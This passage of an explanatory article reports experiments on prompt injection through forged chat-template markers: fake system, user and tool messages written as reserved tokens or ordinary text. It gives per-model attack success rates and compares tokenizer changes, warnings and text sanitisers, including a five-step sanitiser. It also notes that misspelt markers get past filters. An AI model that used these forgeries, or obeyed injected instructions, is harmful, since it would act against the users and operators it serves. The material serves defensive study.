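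The system message in this test described the task and nothing else. Yang and colleagues then added a short warning that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. The results changed completely for some models:

| Model, with the warning | No markers | Forged user message, reserved tokens | Forged user message, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
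| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

With the warning, Llama followed almost no plain instructions, but it still followed almost every forged message with reserved tokens. Escaping the markers under this condition lowered the attack success rate by 48.3 points, close to the 50.2 and 58.2 points in Zhan and colleagues' tests. For Ministral, the reduction was 75.7 points.

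The position of the hostile text matters too. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result, where a model has less reason to expect a request than in a user's message. In Yang and colleagues' tests, forged tool results succeeded 33.1 per cent of the time with reserved tokens and 7.4 per cent without them. Only two of the five models have a tool role in their templates, and nearly all the difference came from Qwen-3.8-27B. With the warning in place, that model's rate fell from 53.4 to 0.7 per cent.

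The reserved token matters most when the model would otherwise ignore the attacker. If a plain instruction or an imitation marker is enough to mislead the model, an attacker gains little from forging the real one, so preventing the forgery gives little protection. GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest example because it obeyed nearly everything with or without the warning.

The figures depend on the attack. With a differently worded instruction and no warning, reserved tokens lowered the average success rate by 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues tested only two wordings and three tasks, and they present their percentages to compare the parts of an attack, not to estimate the risk to a real system.

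### A forged system message that worked better as text

The last row of the earlier table is the most surprising. When the hostile text forged a system message, the nameless tokenizer raised the attack success rate from 46.9 to 68.0 per cent. The average combines large changes in both directions:

| Model | Reserved tokens | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | 90.9% |
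| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 100.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0% | 99.0% |

Yang and colleagues point out that the instruction remains in the user's current message, which the model is about to answer, even after its markers become ordinary text. When the markers are reserved tokens, the forged system message ends and an almost empty user message follows it before the model replies. Some models may have been responding mainly to that last message. This would explain why the forgery worked so poorly on Llama with reserved tokens, though the researchers did not test this.

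Zhan and colleagues tested forged system messages inside tool results, where the ordinary form was much weaker on Llama. Escaping can therefore weaken or strengthen the same kind of forgery, depending on where it appears and what the model does with the remaining text.

Training a model to separate instructions from data can also change the tokenizer's effect. Yang and colleagues tried their tokenizer on three related models released by other researchers. On the one without special training, it reduced the success rate of forged system messages from 98.0 to 66.6 per cent. On a model trained with instructional segment embeddings, which label each token with its source, the success rate fell from 26.0 to 2.0 per cent for forged user messages but rose from 20.6 to 63.2 per cent for forged system messages. A model trained with ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data, resisted both kinds of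 forgery with either tokenizer, but its accuracy on harmless texts was 11.4 points lower than that of the model without special training.

A terminal has no comparable problem. Replacing an ESC with visible characters can make the screen ugly, but it doesn't make the terminal more likely to run the rest of the sequence.

### Cleaning the text instead

A developer who doesn't want to change the tokenizer can remove the markers from the text before tokenization, as StruQ's filter does. Yang and colleagues compared three such sanitisers. One deleted the markers, another replaced each with a placeholder, and the third swapped in characters that look similar but have different codes.

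On the three ordinary tasks, none of them reduced accuracy by more than half a point, because the texts contained no markers. To measure the effect on accuracy when markers are present, the researchers wrote 200 questions about passages that contained them. The model had to copy the passage, identify its first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with the word "redacted".

| Treatment of the text | Correct answers |
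|---|---|
| None, standard tokenizer | 8.5% |
| Markers deleted | 2.2% |
| Markers replaced with a placeholder | 23.0% |
| Similar-looking characters | 24.1% |
| None, nameless tokenizer | 59.9% |

Questions like these come up when a programmer asks a model to explain a faulty chat template or an error log. Deleting the markers removes what the programmer is asking about. The standard tokenizer also did badly, partly because a model that copies a marker may produce the reserved token that ends its own reply. With the nameless tokenizer, the model received every character and could discuss the markers as text. Such questions are probably rare for most services, but the test didn't measure how often they arise.

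Deleting markers had the advantage of removing their appearance as well as their tokens. Forged user messages therefore succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time after deletion, compared with 92.8 per cent with the nameless tokenizer. On Ministral, the figures were 7.8 and 67.2 per cent. But forged tool results succeeded more often after deletion (34.0 per cent) than with the nameless tokenizer (7.4 per cent). No sanitiser affected the misspelt markers, which succeeded 93.0 per cent of the time. A longer list could include those misspellings, but an attacker could choose others.

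Some sanitisers try to cover more than the official markers. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a version of the agent OpenClaw with additional security for organisations such as banks and hospitals. Before outside text enters a prompt, it performs five steps:

1. It replaces the ASCII control characters numbered 0 to 31, except the tab, with a visible symbol.
2. It removes the invisible characters that change the direction of text.
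3. It removes characters of zero width, which can hide inside a word.
4. It adds a label to any line that begins with a role name and a colon, such as "system:", to show that the line is a user's content.
5. It inserts a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, so that the line can't close a quotation that the program has opened.

The third step must come before the fifth, because it would otherwise remove the character that the fifth step adds. If the first step treats line feeds as the paper describes, it joins all the lines of a document into one, so the last two steps check only the beginning of the text.

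The fourth step handles the kind of marker that HTML escaping leaves untouched. It adds a label and keeps the original words, so the model can still quote a play or an interview that contains such markers. But none of the five steps checks for the names of a model's reserved tokens, so a tokenizer that converts those names into reserved tokens would still do so. The third step also causes problems for some languages, such as Persian, which uses a zero-width character to separate parts of a word.

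The sanitiser is meant to turn hidden tricks into visible text, and a separate function reports suspicious phrases without changing them. Metere does not promise a complete defence against prompt injection. The framework passes all 356 of its tests in about one second, which is too fast for a language model to have taken part. The tests can therefore confirm that the sanitiser changes the text as intended, but not that a model then ignores the instructions in it.
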